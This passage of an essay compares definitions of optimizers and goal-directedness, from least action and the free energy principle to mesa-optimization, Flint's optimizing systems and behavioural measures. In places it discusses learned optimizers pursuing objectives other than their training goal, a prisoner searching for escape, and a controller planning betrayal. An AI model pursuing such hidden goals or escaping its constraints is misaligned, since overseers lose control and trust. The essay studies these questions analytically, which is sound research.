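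Ramstead and colleagues also argue that mechanics explains how a system behaves and a principle explains why. Their example is stationary action, which they explain by saying that systems tend to use no more energy than they need. This is close to Maupertuis's claim that nature is thrifty. In support, they write that the accumulated difference between kinetic and potential energy is zero on the true path, which is wrong. It is −33.3 joule-seconds for the thrown ball and zero for a ball that stays in the hand.

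In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a reply to Michael Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, Friston explains that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence that people can interpret in several ways. He adds that this equivalence licenses a teleological interpretation of any brain, at a suitable scale. The equivalence permits that interpretation but gives no reason to prefer it to a purely physical one, just as the equivalence of Newton's law and stationary action gives no reason to prefer a teleological interpretation of the ball's motion.

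### Boundaries in models and in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues accused Friston and his followers of treating a modelling device as a real boundary. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning about variables in a statistical model. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish these "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to mark where an organism ends and the world begins. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish Friston blankets, and that moving from one to the other requires philosophical assumptions that the theory's supporters rarely defend.

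For example, suppose we model road accidents and assume that rain makes roads wet and that wet roads cause accidents. The wetness of the road is then a Markov blanket between rain and accidents. If we add that rain also causes accidents by reducing visibility, wetness alone is no longer a blanket, although nothing about the road has changed. Nobody would call wetness the boundary of an object in either model.

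A defender can answer that the principle concerns physical dynamics, where one part either affects another directly or does not. Ramstead and colleagues emphasise the cases where it does not, and add that a blanket need not be a boundary in space. This gives blankets a physical basis but weakens the original claim, because if we can draw a blanket around many different sets of variables, finding one does not show that we have found an organism.

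### How many systems qualify

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the principle on some of the simplest systems that could satisfy it, namely linear systems with random disturbances and mostly weak coupling between their parts. They found that a system can lack a Markov blanket even when its inside and outside are not directly coupled.

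A wall between a room and a yard shows why. Suppose the wall's temperature affects the air on both sides but the air doesn't affect the wall. If the wall was hot an hour ago, both sides may still be warm even though the wall has since cooled, so they are related through the wall's past as well as its present. If all three temperatures return to their averages at the same rate, with equally strong disturbances, and the wall's influence on the air equals that rate, the correlation between the room and yard temperatures is 0.33. Knowing the wall's present temperature reduces it only to 0.2.

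The leftover correlation disappears if influences are equally strong in both directions and weak enough for the temperatures to settle. Aguilera and colleagues found a few other exceptions, such as weakly coupled systems arranged in a one-way loop.

The principle also requires that no solenoidal flow cross the boundary. Such flows carry a system round in circles without changing how often it visits each state. In the weakly coupled systems, excluding them across the boundary forces the coupling between the system's parts to be symmetrical, so that any two parts affect each other equally. Living things rarely have this symmetry. Light has a large effect on an eye, for instance, but the eye has almost none on the light.

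Their last objection applies even to systems that qualify. The derivation uses the average flow, or the average rate of change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state. In the example of the wall with symmetrical influences, the room is warming as often as it is cooling when the wall is at 18°C, so the average flow is zero. But the most likely room temperature still shifts whenever the wall's temperature does. The average flow therefore doesn't describe what the room will do next, which depends on the room's history.

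In some later work, supporters claimed only that systems behave, on average, as if they were inferring. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the statement that organisms in a population maximise their fitness on average. Even if that statement is true, it is little help in predicting what any one organism will do.

### The defenders' replies

Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa replied in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) by working out when missing connections produce a blanket in systems whose long-run states follow a bell curve. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel accepted that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations were largely correct and that the version they criticised does not suit certain simple systems. He denied that this was fatal to the principle, and conjectured that a version based on whole paths would restore its explanatory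 power.

The change to paths does solve the problem with the wall. The room and the yard have nothing in common except the wall, so the correlation between them vanishes once we know the wall's entire temperature history. The same holds for any system in which the outside drives only the sensory states, the inside drives only the active states, and each part has its own independent disturbances. This version also doesn't require the system to have settled into its usual states.

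The defence makes the principle this general by making it less informative. In the path-based version, least action means that the most likely path is the most likely, and the blanket follows from which parts affect which. The principle then covers a great many systems, including the wall, but it no longer separates systems that pursue something from those that do not. Ramstead and colleagues compare it to stationary action, which they say nobody can falsify until someone applies it to a particular system. Stationary action is informative once we restrict the Lagrangian to real kinetic and potential energies, and the free energy principle needs a comparable restriction.

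*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), by Friston and six colleagues, sorts systems, which it calls particles, into kinds. Inert particles have no active states, while active ones do. In a "strange" particle, the active states affect the internal states only indirectly, through their effects on the senses. The particle therefore looks as if it infers what it is doing, which gives it an apparent agency.

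This classification marks a difference, but it doesn't separate pursuing a goal from merely reacting. A simple thermostat arguably has the required causal structure, because its switch affects its sensor only through the heater and the air. The classification also doesn't require the particle to compare possible actions, so a strange particle need not be an optimizer by mechanism.

### Goals all the way down

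Other scientists have connected least action with goals more directly. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that goal-directed behaviour is rooted in physics, because some physical laws, such as Fermat's principle, involve optimization. He compares a light ray entering water to a lifeguard who runs along the beach before swimming, because running is faster. The biologist Michael Levin treats least action as the lowest grade of goal-directedness, on a continuous scale that rises through cells and animals to people.

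A continuous scale avoids an arbitrary line between things with goals and things without, and it encourages biologists to test what a cell or tissue can do instead of assuming that it has no goals. Such a scale can still mark differences when everything has a score on it, as temperature does, though critics argue otherwise.

But a thermometer measures something that hot things have more of. A person does not obey least action any more fully than a ball does, so least action cannot be what increases along Levin's scale. Something like Braithwaite's plasticity increases instead, and a ball in flight lacks it. Tegmark's comparison has the same weakness, because the lifeguard, unlike light, will change course if the swimmer drifts. Physics may well explain how lifeguards came to exist, but it does not follow that their goals are an advanced form of what light does.

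In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider systems that receive inputs and produce outputs in steps. They prove that any such system's behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal, given some beliefs about its environment. If the behaviour contains no randomness, we can choose the goal and beliefs so that no other behaviour is as good. It is enough to suppose the system believes that any other action would permanently ruin its chances of success. We could attribute such beliefs to a stone about falling, or to Dennett's lectern about standing still. McGregor and colleagues accept that such explanations are rarely useful, and that their theory does not yet identify the better ones.

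The free energy principle is more restrictive in one respect, because it ties a system's supposed beliefs to its actual environment. This rules out the imaginary beliefs attributed to the lectern, but not the accurate labels applied to the house.

Kapelko's *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) applies these ideas to mesa-optimizers. It defines an ideal agent by a mixture of curiosity and empowerment, where empowerment is how much the agent's actions influence what it later senses. Kapelko concludes that training large networks is likely to produce agency, and proposes detecting mesa-optimizers by how close they come to the ideal.

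The argument is too weak to support that conclusion. Kapelko tested no networks, and the paper's "empirical evidence" is a table in which Kapelko assigned six common goals, such as self-preservation, to curiosity or empowerment by hand. The agent is supposed to minimise a sum that includes empowerment, so if the weights are positive, it would try to lose influence. Kapelko also asserts without proof that the sum is convex, a property that makes a function easy to minimise, and relies on this to argue that agency emerges quickly.

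Even a repaired version would have trouble detecting mesa-optimizers, because it compares the rewards that a system's behaviour would maximize. A stored table of perfect moves at noughts and crosses would get the same score as a program that found those moves by searching.

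## Defining an optimizer in AI safety research, 2008–2020

The free energy principle covers too many systems to single out the ones that pursue something. People worried about dangerous AI had been looking for a narrower test since at least 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* to measure optimization by its results. He reasoned that a powerful optimizer brings about outcomes that rank high in its own preferences and would hardly ever happen by chance.

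### Counting in bits

To apply the measure, we list the possible outcomes, rank them by preference, and count how many rank at least as high as the one that occurred:

bits = log₂ (possible outcomes / outcomes ranked at least as high)

Suppose a room has ten lamps, each on or off, so there are 1,024 possible combinations. The person in the room wants as many lamps on as possible.

| Lamps on | Combinations at least as good | Bits |
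|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

A random setting of the switches would light all ten lamps once in 1,024 tries, so that outcome is worth 10 bits.

The score depends on the ranking. If the person cares only about the lamp by the door, half of the combinations are as good as having all ten on, so that outcome scores 1 bit. If the person prefers darkness, it scores 0. Any combination, even a haphazard one, scores 10 bits under a ranking that puts it alone at the top. Mathematicians had found a similar freedom to choose the quantity in mechanics, where several quantities fit the same motion. Of the sliding puck's three motions, the one that starts with a wait ranks last by v² and scores 0 bits, but it ranks second by v⁴ and scores 0.6.

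The score also depends on the alternatives. If each lamp has a dimmer with four levels, there are about a million combinations, and having every lamp at full brightness scores 20 bits instead of 10. The score depends, too, on how likely we assume each outcome would be without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this assumption explicit as a "default distribution". If each on/off lamp would be on nine times out of ten anyway, all ten would be on 35 per cent of the time, and the score falls from 10 bits to 1.5.

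For the thrown ball, the score depends entirely on this choice. The true flight has the least action of the five we first compared, so it scores 2.3 bits. If we compare 2,001 flights, by raising the factor a from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.001, it scores 11 bits, and finer steps raise the score without limit. But only one flight obeys Newton's law after a given throw, so the ball scores zero if we count only flights that could really happen.

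Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. If a coin lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 tosses, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answered that we should attribute preferences only when doing so shortens our description of what happens. Naming the sequence as a goal takes about 30 bits, as many as it saves. Yudkowsky added that there must be no better description that avoids optimization. We can describe a coin that always lands heads by saying just that, without attributing a wish to it. These conditions resemble Dennett's test for the intentional stance, and Yudkowsky accepted that they concern our knowledge more than the system itself.

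A commenter pointed out that a high score does not always imply an optimizer. If any optimizer we have reason to expect would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none is present, even though chance does so well only once in 1,024 tries. Another complained that the measure does not account for how many attempts the process needed. Yudkowsky had replied to a similar point that the measure is not about effort, since a problem that one mind finds hard may be trivial for another.

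### The bottle cap

Ten years later, the AI researcher Daniel Filan worried that engineers might train a network for high reward without noticing that it also selects its own actions by some other standard that happened to correlate with reward during training. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), he wanted a definition that people could check against a program's code before running it. A definition like Yudkowsky's fails for this purpose because it depends on our being unable to predict the system mechanically, and anyone who has the code can calculate what the program will do.

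Filan considered a simpler definition, on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle cap meets this condition because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing. Filan credited the example to a conversation with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher.

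Yudkowsky's extra condition excludes the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "a thing that wants to keep water in". Filan therefore gave a second example, his liver, which is too complicated to exclude this way. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would raise his bank balance much further. But the liver processes chemicals and does not optimize his bank balance.

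One commenter suggested that the definition does identify things downstream of an optimizer. Another replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the crust.

The definition also wrongly excludes some optimizers, as Filan later noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who seem responsible for an act even though they could not have avoided it. Suppose a chess program has an equally strong backup that takes over if the program fails. Removing the program would not change the results, so by this definition it is not optimizing for a win, even though it searches for good moves throughout the game.

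These cases all arise because the definition compares the actual world with a world without the system, and that comparison doesn't show how the system works. Filan concluded that a better definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system. Gradient descent, for example, counts as optimization because we can see that each step improves on the last.

### Search scored by an objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used the bottle cap example and based their definition on Filan's advice. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The paper introduced the word "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word that they take as the opposite of "meta", because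 the learned optimizer sits below the training algorithm.

Under the word "internally", whether a system is an optimizer depends on its structure, so a stored table of perfect moves at noughts and crosses is not one. The paper distinguishes what a system is *optimized* to do from what, if anything, it *optimizes* for.

The next requirement is a set of options to search, which deals with the old problem of who supplies the alternatives. We choose which impossible flights to compare with the ball's actual flight, but a chess program itself generates the moves it compares, and someone who reads its code can list them.

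The objective that the network uses in its search likewise determines which quantity it is optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues call this the mesa-objective and distinguish it from the "behavioural objective", which an observer could infer from the network's actions. They concede that even a brick has a behavioural objective, if only one that assigns 1 to doing what the brick does and 0 to anything else. The observer doesn't get to choose the mesa-objective, and, as with the warehouse robot, it need not match the training objective.

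On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Filan asked Hubinger why the definition should not be about behaviour, given that gradient descent selects mainly for behaviour. Hubinger answered that we cannot tell a network that searches from one made of rules of thumb by how it behaves in training. Which of the two we get, he said, depends on the training algorithm's other biases, such as a preference for simple networks. We cannot ask whether an optimizer is simple until we know what one looks like inside.

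Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, used Yudkowsky's bits to argue that varied environments favour search. Suppose that training can supply P bits of optimization, and that a network will meet N kinds of situation, each needing different behaviour. Training can spend all its bits on ready-made responses, which gives each situation P/N. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits afresh in every situation:

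bits per situation = (P − f(x))/N + x

Let P be 1,000, and let a search worth 20 bits cost 500 to build.

| Kinds of situation | Ready-made responses only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 70 |
| 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20.5 |

Search does better once there are more than 25 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One of them is that the two kinds of bits can be added together. A bit from training halves the set of possible networks, while a bit from the network's own search halves the set of possible actions, and the two need not be equally useful.

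### Explicit objectives, rules of thumb and ants

Moving the question inside the system makes it a question of fact, but the definition does not always give a clear answer. Consider the gradient descent that found the ball's path. A programmer could write it so that it calculates the action's slope at each step. But with the numbers used there, each step amounts to this rule:

new a = a/3 + 2/3

A program containing only this line makes the same improvements in the same order, yet it contains no action, slope or objective. If "explicitly represented" means that someone can point to the objective in the code, only the first program is an optimizer.

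Matthew Barnett pressed this point in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, which takes "explicit" to mean that we could easily extract the objective. Barnett doubted that anyone could extract a consistent objective from a human brain. People would then fail the definition, even though Hubinger and colleagues had used them as an example of mesa-optimizers. A commenter asked whether an objective stored in the connections between neurons should count. If it does, the word "explicit" excludes very little, but if it doesn't, the definition may exclude most neural networks too.

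Barnett also argued that people mostly act on rules of thumb and weigh three or four options at most. Another commenter replied with an example of three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Bob for an hour a day, and Carol never, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives much as Carol does. But five locks that each work 90 per cent of the time will hold Carol with 99.999 per cent probability, while Bob will look for a way to make all five fail together. The reply is a good one because a system that searches only occasionally can be nearly as dangerous as one that always does. The definition should therefore apply to parts of a system's behaviour and not require search to explain all of it.

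It does not help with systems that never search. In *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Barnett imagined training a neural network to land a spacecraft on pads that are always red. The network learns a few fixed rules, such as pushing a little harder on one side when the red ground is to the left. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the craft will steer competently into the crater without comparing any options.

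Hubinger replied in the comments that such simple cases are possible, but that capabilities robust enough to be a serious risk probably need search. Barnett had also given a more elaborate example, in which fixed rules call powerful subroutines to prove theorems or plan routes. Hubinger saw this as ordinary optimization with an objective that changes from case to case, while Barnett thought that an objective full of special cases explains no more than the rules themselves. Each view seems right for some systems. A lander that follows three rules is easier to understand through those rules, but if a rule calls a route planner, we also need to know the planner's objective.

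A third difficulty is that search may be spread across a whole system. A commenter gave the example of ants, which search collectively whether or not any single ant does. The same collective behaviour can go wrong and send them walking in a circle, a "death spiral" that no one would guess from the basic pattern. A network could likewise divide its comparisons among many parts, none of which holds the options or the objective.

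One of Hubinger's co-authors conceded in reply to Barnett that mesa-optimization is too specific a concept for the practical worry that a network may keep its skills in new situations but use them for the wrong end. The co-author still wanted to keep the idea of a goal that differs from the training objective, without tying it to search. Hubinger and colleagues had already written in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

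### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) objected that the 2019 definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization, which he calls selection and control. A selection process, such as gradient descent, can produce any of its options, test it, and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile adjusts its course using partial information, and each turn affects which courses remain open.

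This difference matters for Yudkowsky's measure because a selection process has actual alternatives to count and an explicit score. The missile flies only one path, so we have to imagine the other paths it might have flown, decide how likely each would have been, and often guess what it is aiming at. Critics of least action had the same trouble with the ball, which makes only one flight, although the computer that finds its path is a selection process. The missile has sensors and can steer, but like the ball, it has no real alternatives to its path.

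Demski arranges examples by degree. A bottle cap has no useful sensors or means of acting. A thermostat corrects errors. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat with no stored target, and a guided missile may contain a simple model of where its target is but probably steers by formula. Only the last example, a chess program, contains a search. To its opponent, the program is a control process, because it cannot take back a move, but internally it is a selection process. Demski thinks that systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, and that a controller without search could still be badly misaligned, though it would not plan a betrayal.

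Demski tries several criteria for separating selection from control and finds exceptions to each. Perfect feedback fails as a criterion because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. The freedom to ignore intermediate results also fails, because natural selection works on living populations and so lacks that freedom. The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. This suggestion is still useful for studying a neural network, because a test for internal search will miss a capable controller.

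### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) gave a definition that covers controllers. As Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar summarise it in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, an optimizing system moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, despite disturbances along the way. Nothing in this requires a search or a stored objective. Krakovna and Kumar sort four of Flint's examples:

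| System | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No |
| Satellite in orbit | No |
| Ball in a valley | Yes |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Yes |

The cap stays in place but does not return if dislodged. A push permanently changes the path of a satellite or a thrown ball, so Flint's definition excludes the motions that started the dispute over least action. It includes the ball in the valley, which is equivalent to the marble in the bowl that Nagel had tried to exclude by requiring independent variables. Flint instead grades systems by how much disturbance they withstand (robustness) and by how small a change would give them a different target (retargetability). Adding a robot that returns the ball to the valley makes the system more robust.

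Krakovna and Kumar tried to make these grades exact in the Game of Life, a grid on which each square is alive or dead and a fixed rule determines the next generation. A pattern is robust for a target, within a set of surroundings, if it reaches the target in all of them. At first they counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because small clusters of live squares that cannot sustain themselves die out and leave it empty. But any finite pattern withstands such clusters, so every pattern would have qualified. They also left open how to measure the size of a target or of a change. Without such a measure, retargetability does not clearly distinguish a thermostat from a marble in a bowl, since turning the dial or tilting the bowl changes the target.

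Flint's definition needs a choice of variables, much as Yudkowsky's needs a choice of alternatives. In mechanics without friction, a range of starting states keeps its total size as it evolves, if we count the range of momenta as well as of positions. A system whose complete state obeys Hamilton's principle can therefore never shrink a wide range of starting states to a small target. The marble's range of states shrinks only because its energy warms the bowl and we leave the bowl's molecules out of the description. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that forcing a switch into one position moves disorder somewhere else, perhaps into waste heat, and that this counts as optimization because we care about the switch and not about the heat.

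Optimization done in a single step is also hard to classify. Gradient descent on the ball's action passes Flint's test, because if someone resets a to 0.5 halfway through, it still heads for 1. But a program could use algebra to get the answer in one step, by dividing 66.7 by twice 33.3. This program reliably finds the optimum, but it has no intermediate steps in which to recover from a disturbance, and if someone changes its answer afterwards, the answer stays wrong. It therefore fails Flint's test unless we count every new run as a recovery. It also fails the 2019 definition, because it never compares two options. Many neural networks, too, turn an input into an output in a single pass.

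Commenters on Demski's essay debated whether internal search is just a special case of Flint's definition. One held that it is. Another answered that a program with a false picture of the world may search well and reach nothing, to which the first replied that the search still converges inside the program's own memory. If the target has to lie in the outside world, neither definition contains the other:

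| System | Searches internally | Reaches a small target despite disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in flight | No | No |
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes |
| House with a thermostat | No | Yes |
| Stored table of perfect moves | No | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program given the wrong position | Yes | No |

### Uses and amendments since 2025

Both definitions remain in use. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, adopts the 2019 definition of mesa-optimization and the reasons for expecting it: compactness, varied environments and tasks that need planning. It says these pressures make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems, a more confident claim than the original, which offered hypotheses and a toy model. Kapelko, whose test for mesa-optimizers does not require search, notes that agents are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.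 The size of that fraction depends on what we count as possible, as with Yudkowsky's lamps.

The wiki of Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, is closer to Flint's view. Its undated page *Defining optimization* says that no formal definition is generally accepted, and Filan had likewise written in a later review that no one had met the bottle cap challenge. The group chooses to "bite this bullet" and call marbles and bowls optimizers, while reserving the word "agents" for a more interesting class. This is consistent, but the definition of an agent must then supply the distinction that Nagel wanted.

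A companion page, *Optimizer*, proposes a test for when we can credit the optimization to one part of a system. The test compares two states that differ only in one region. If one state leads to the target and the other does not, that region is a good candidate for the optimizer. In a heated house, replacing a working thermostat with a jammed one would pick out the thermostat, but replacing a working heater with a broken one would also pick out the heater. Similarly, smashing the bowl would pick out the bowl. The page expresses doubt that the test is sufficient, because some parts can matter only in combination.

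An answer to a recent online question, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, applies Flint's idea to language models. AlphaGo tries to win from any position, whereas a language model with only its basic training will do something quite different if its prompt changes, so the answer rates the language model as less of an optimizer. That is correct by Flint's measure of robustness, but a system that takes up a new target after a small change to its input scores highly on Flint's other measure, retargetability. Krakovna and Kumar had noticed this tension in a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer. The pattern calculates whatever its input specifies, so it is not robust to surroundings that alter the input.

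## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour and intervention, 2018–2025

To calculate Yudkowsky's bits, we must already have a ranking of results. With a trained network, we usually have the behaviour and want to find the ranking, if there is one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to collect as much reward as it can, have worked on a version of this problem since the late 1990s. They describe a program's behaviour by its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and look for a reward that the policy would maximise.

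Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that the problem of finding a reward that explains a policy always has a useless solution. If every action gets the same reward, every policy is optimal. We can also tailor a reward to any deterministic policy by rewarding only the actions it takes, as Hubinger and colleagues did for a brick. We therefore learn as little from finding that some reward fits a policy as from finding that some Lagrangian fits a motion when we may add any variables we like.

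### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Engineers meet this ambiguity when they add bonuses to speed up learning. A program that receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal may take a long time to find it, so it helps to reward progress. But a careless bonus changes which policy is best. Suppose a mouse starts two squares from a piece of cheese worth 1, and a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. If we add a reward of 1 for every step towards the cheese and no penalty for steps away, walking straight to the cheese yields a total of 2.8, but walking back and forth forever yields 5.3.

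In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that one form of bonus is always safe. We give each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. Over two moves, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the bonuses add up to

[0.9Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + 0.9[0.9Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = 0.81Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the square in between cancels. If the potential is minus the distance to the cheese, the mouse earns the following amounts on three of its routes.

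| Distance from the cheese along the route | Cheese | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 2 | 2.90 |
| 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 2 | 2.73 |
| 2, 2, 2 and so on for ever | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The bonuses raise every route by the same amount, so the direct route is still the best.

The same cancellation explains why we can add the rate of change of a function to the thrown ball's Lagrangian without changing its flight. The parallel is exact only if rewards do not lose value over time and all routes share both end points. The flights we compare for the ball all end in the hand at 2 seconds, whereas the mouse may end up anywhere. The mouse's bonuses still add up to the same total on every route, because the potential is zero at the cheese and, on a route that never ends, the loss of value over time shrinks the last term to zero. Another difference is that engineers add the bonuses to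 change how quickly the program learns, while rewriting the Lagrangian changes nothing about the ball.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus will change which policy is best in some environment. But in a single environment, many unrelated rewards may fit the same policy, just as the sum of v² and the sum of v⁴ both fit the steady puck. A mouse that runs to the cheese in the corner may want the cheese or the corner. Moving the cheese can show which, just as the passenger on the train distinguished v² from v⁴ by watching the puck from another frame of reference.

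### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues dealt with useless explanations by making goals compete with mechanical rules. In their test, an "agent" description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly take the best action towards it. A "device" description states directly which output follows which input. If both kinds start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

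where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted only to the square in front and the last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ sets of rules. The table gives the surprise (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) of several paths under each kind of description.

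| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at every wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

In the second row, the difference of 6.9 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The test also attributes the clumsy path in the third row to an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple set of reactions leads there. The moves in the last row followed no rule, so neither description fits them, but the test allows only those two and gives the device a probability of 92 per cent.

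On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The agent description with a fixed goal had a surprise of 92.1, against 64.5 for the device description, so the triangle counted as a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent's goal change along the way, the agent description's surprise fell to 30.3 and the triangle counted as an agent. The verdict depends on which descriptions the observer thought to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

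The falling stone was only an informal example, but we can apply Bayes' rule to it. Suppose the only agent description is a stone that makes its action stationary between given end points, and the only device description is Newton's law. Both then give the real flight a probability of 1. If the probability that the stone is an agent starts at one half, it stays there however many flights we watch, so only a prior preference for one kind of description could decide between them.

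### Letting the beliefs vary as well

McGregor and colleagues prove that any behaviour without randomness is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs, and they consider this a challenge to tests of this kind. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their grid world by allowing only four goals and assuming that the agent knows the grid. When we do not know what a system believes, its behaviour can be misleading about its goals.

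Suppose a system has to succeed only once. Its first move succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes it to a room where only button A works. Otherwise it fails and ends up in an identical room where only button B works. The system cannot tell which room it is in. It should press B, because the choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded. An observer who thought it wanted a second success would conclude that it was sure of being in the room where B works, when the chance of that is only 10 per cent. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system acts optimally, we can always describe its beliefs as changing by Bayes' theorem, provided we treat it as learning at every step that it has not yet succeeded. This can fail if the system's memory is limited.

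Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use the system's internal states to narrow the choice. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot fully observe its situation.) They assign a belief to each internal state. When an input moves the system to a new state, that state's belief must be the one Bayes' theorem gives, and the system's outputs must be the best actions given its beliefs. If both conditions hold, the system and the interpretation together count as an agent.

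This rules out many interpretations, because they don't fit the way the states change. But the beliefs need only be consistent, not true. Biehl and Virgo note that even a machine without outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences hidden states, though the world it influences exists only in that interpretation.

### The mouse that usually finds the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the classification of systems as agents or devices with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, can tell which one holds the cheese, and goes to it 80 per cent of the time.

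To calculate the score, we first guess a utility, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each possible rate of success, we then take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it pursues the cheese. These policies choose an action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's utility. At β = 0 the mouse picks a side at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. We choose the β that predicts the real mouse best and compare the average logarithm of its predictions with that of a coin toss:

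0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

| Chance of going to the cheese | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0.69 |

The highest score, 0.69, is the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit, the unit Yudkowsky used. A stone that can fall in only one way scores zero, because it has one option and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

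On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. The difference between a maximum and a minimum matters a great deal for goals, although Euler thought it of no consequence in nature and was right about a ball. MacDermott and colleagues mention the problem and suggest making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

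They also tested the measure on a grid where a program has to reach the far corner without stepping off a cliff, while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four, and at each size they measured how goal-directed the best policy was with respect to both the reward they had set and the best-fitting reward a search could find.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the reward they set | Score for the best reward found |
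|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A large goal is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of aiming. The second score stays high because the program heads for the nearest goal squares, and an observer would therefore infer a narrower goal than the one it had. The search ought to do at least as well as the reward MacDermott and colleagues set, so the 34.3 in the first row means that it missed the best answer. They warn that the search gives only a lower bound.

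The score also depends on what the utility may refer to. If it may refer to the system's actions, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because we can again choose a utility that rewards whatever the system does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring utility over outcomes, such as the mouse's position. They remark that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes. But if we leave out the outcome a system actually pursues, its score may be misleadingly low.

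Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, restrict the rewards instead. They count a policy as goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many sparse rewards, which are given in only a few situations, and they tried this definition in toy environments. The restriction excludes rewards tailored to every step, much as requiring a Lagrangian to consist of real kinetic and potential energies excludes Lagrangians contrived to fit a particular motion. But it may suit some goals badly, such as a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at 20°C all day, because the natural reward for that goal is given at every moment.

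### Changing what an action does

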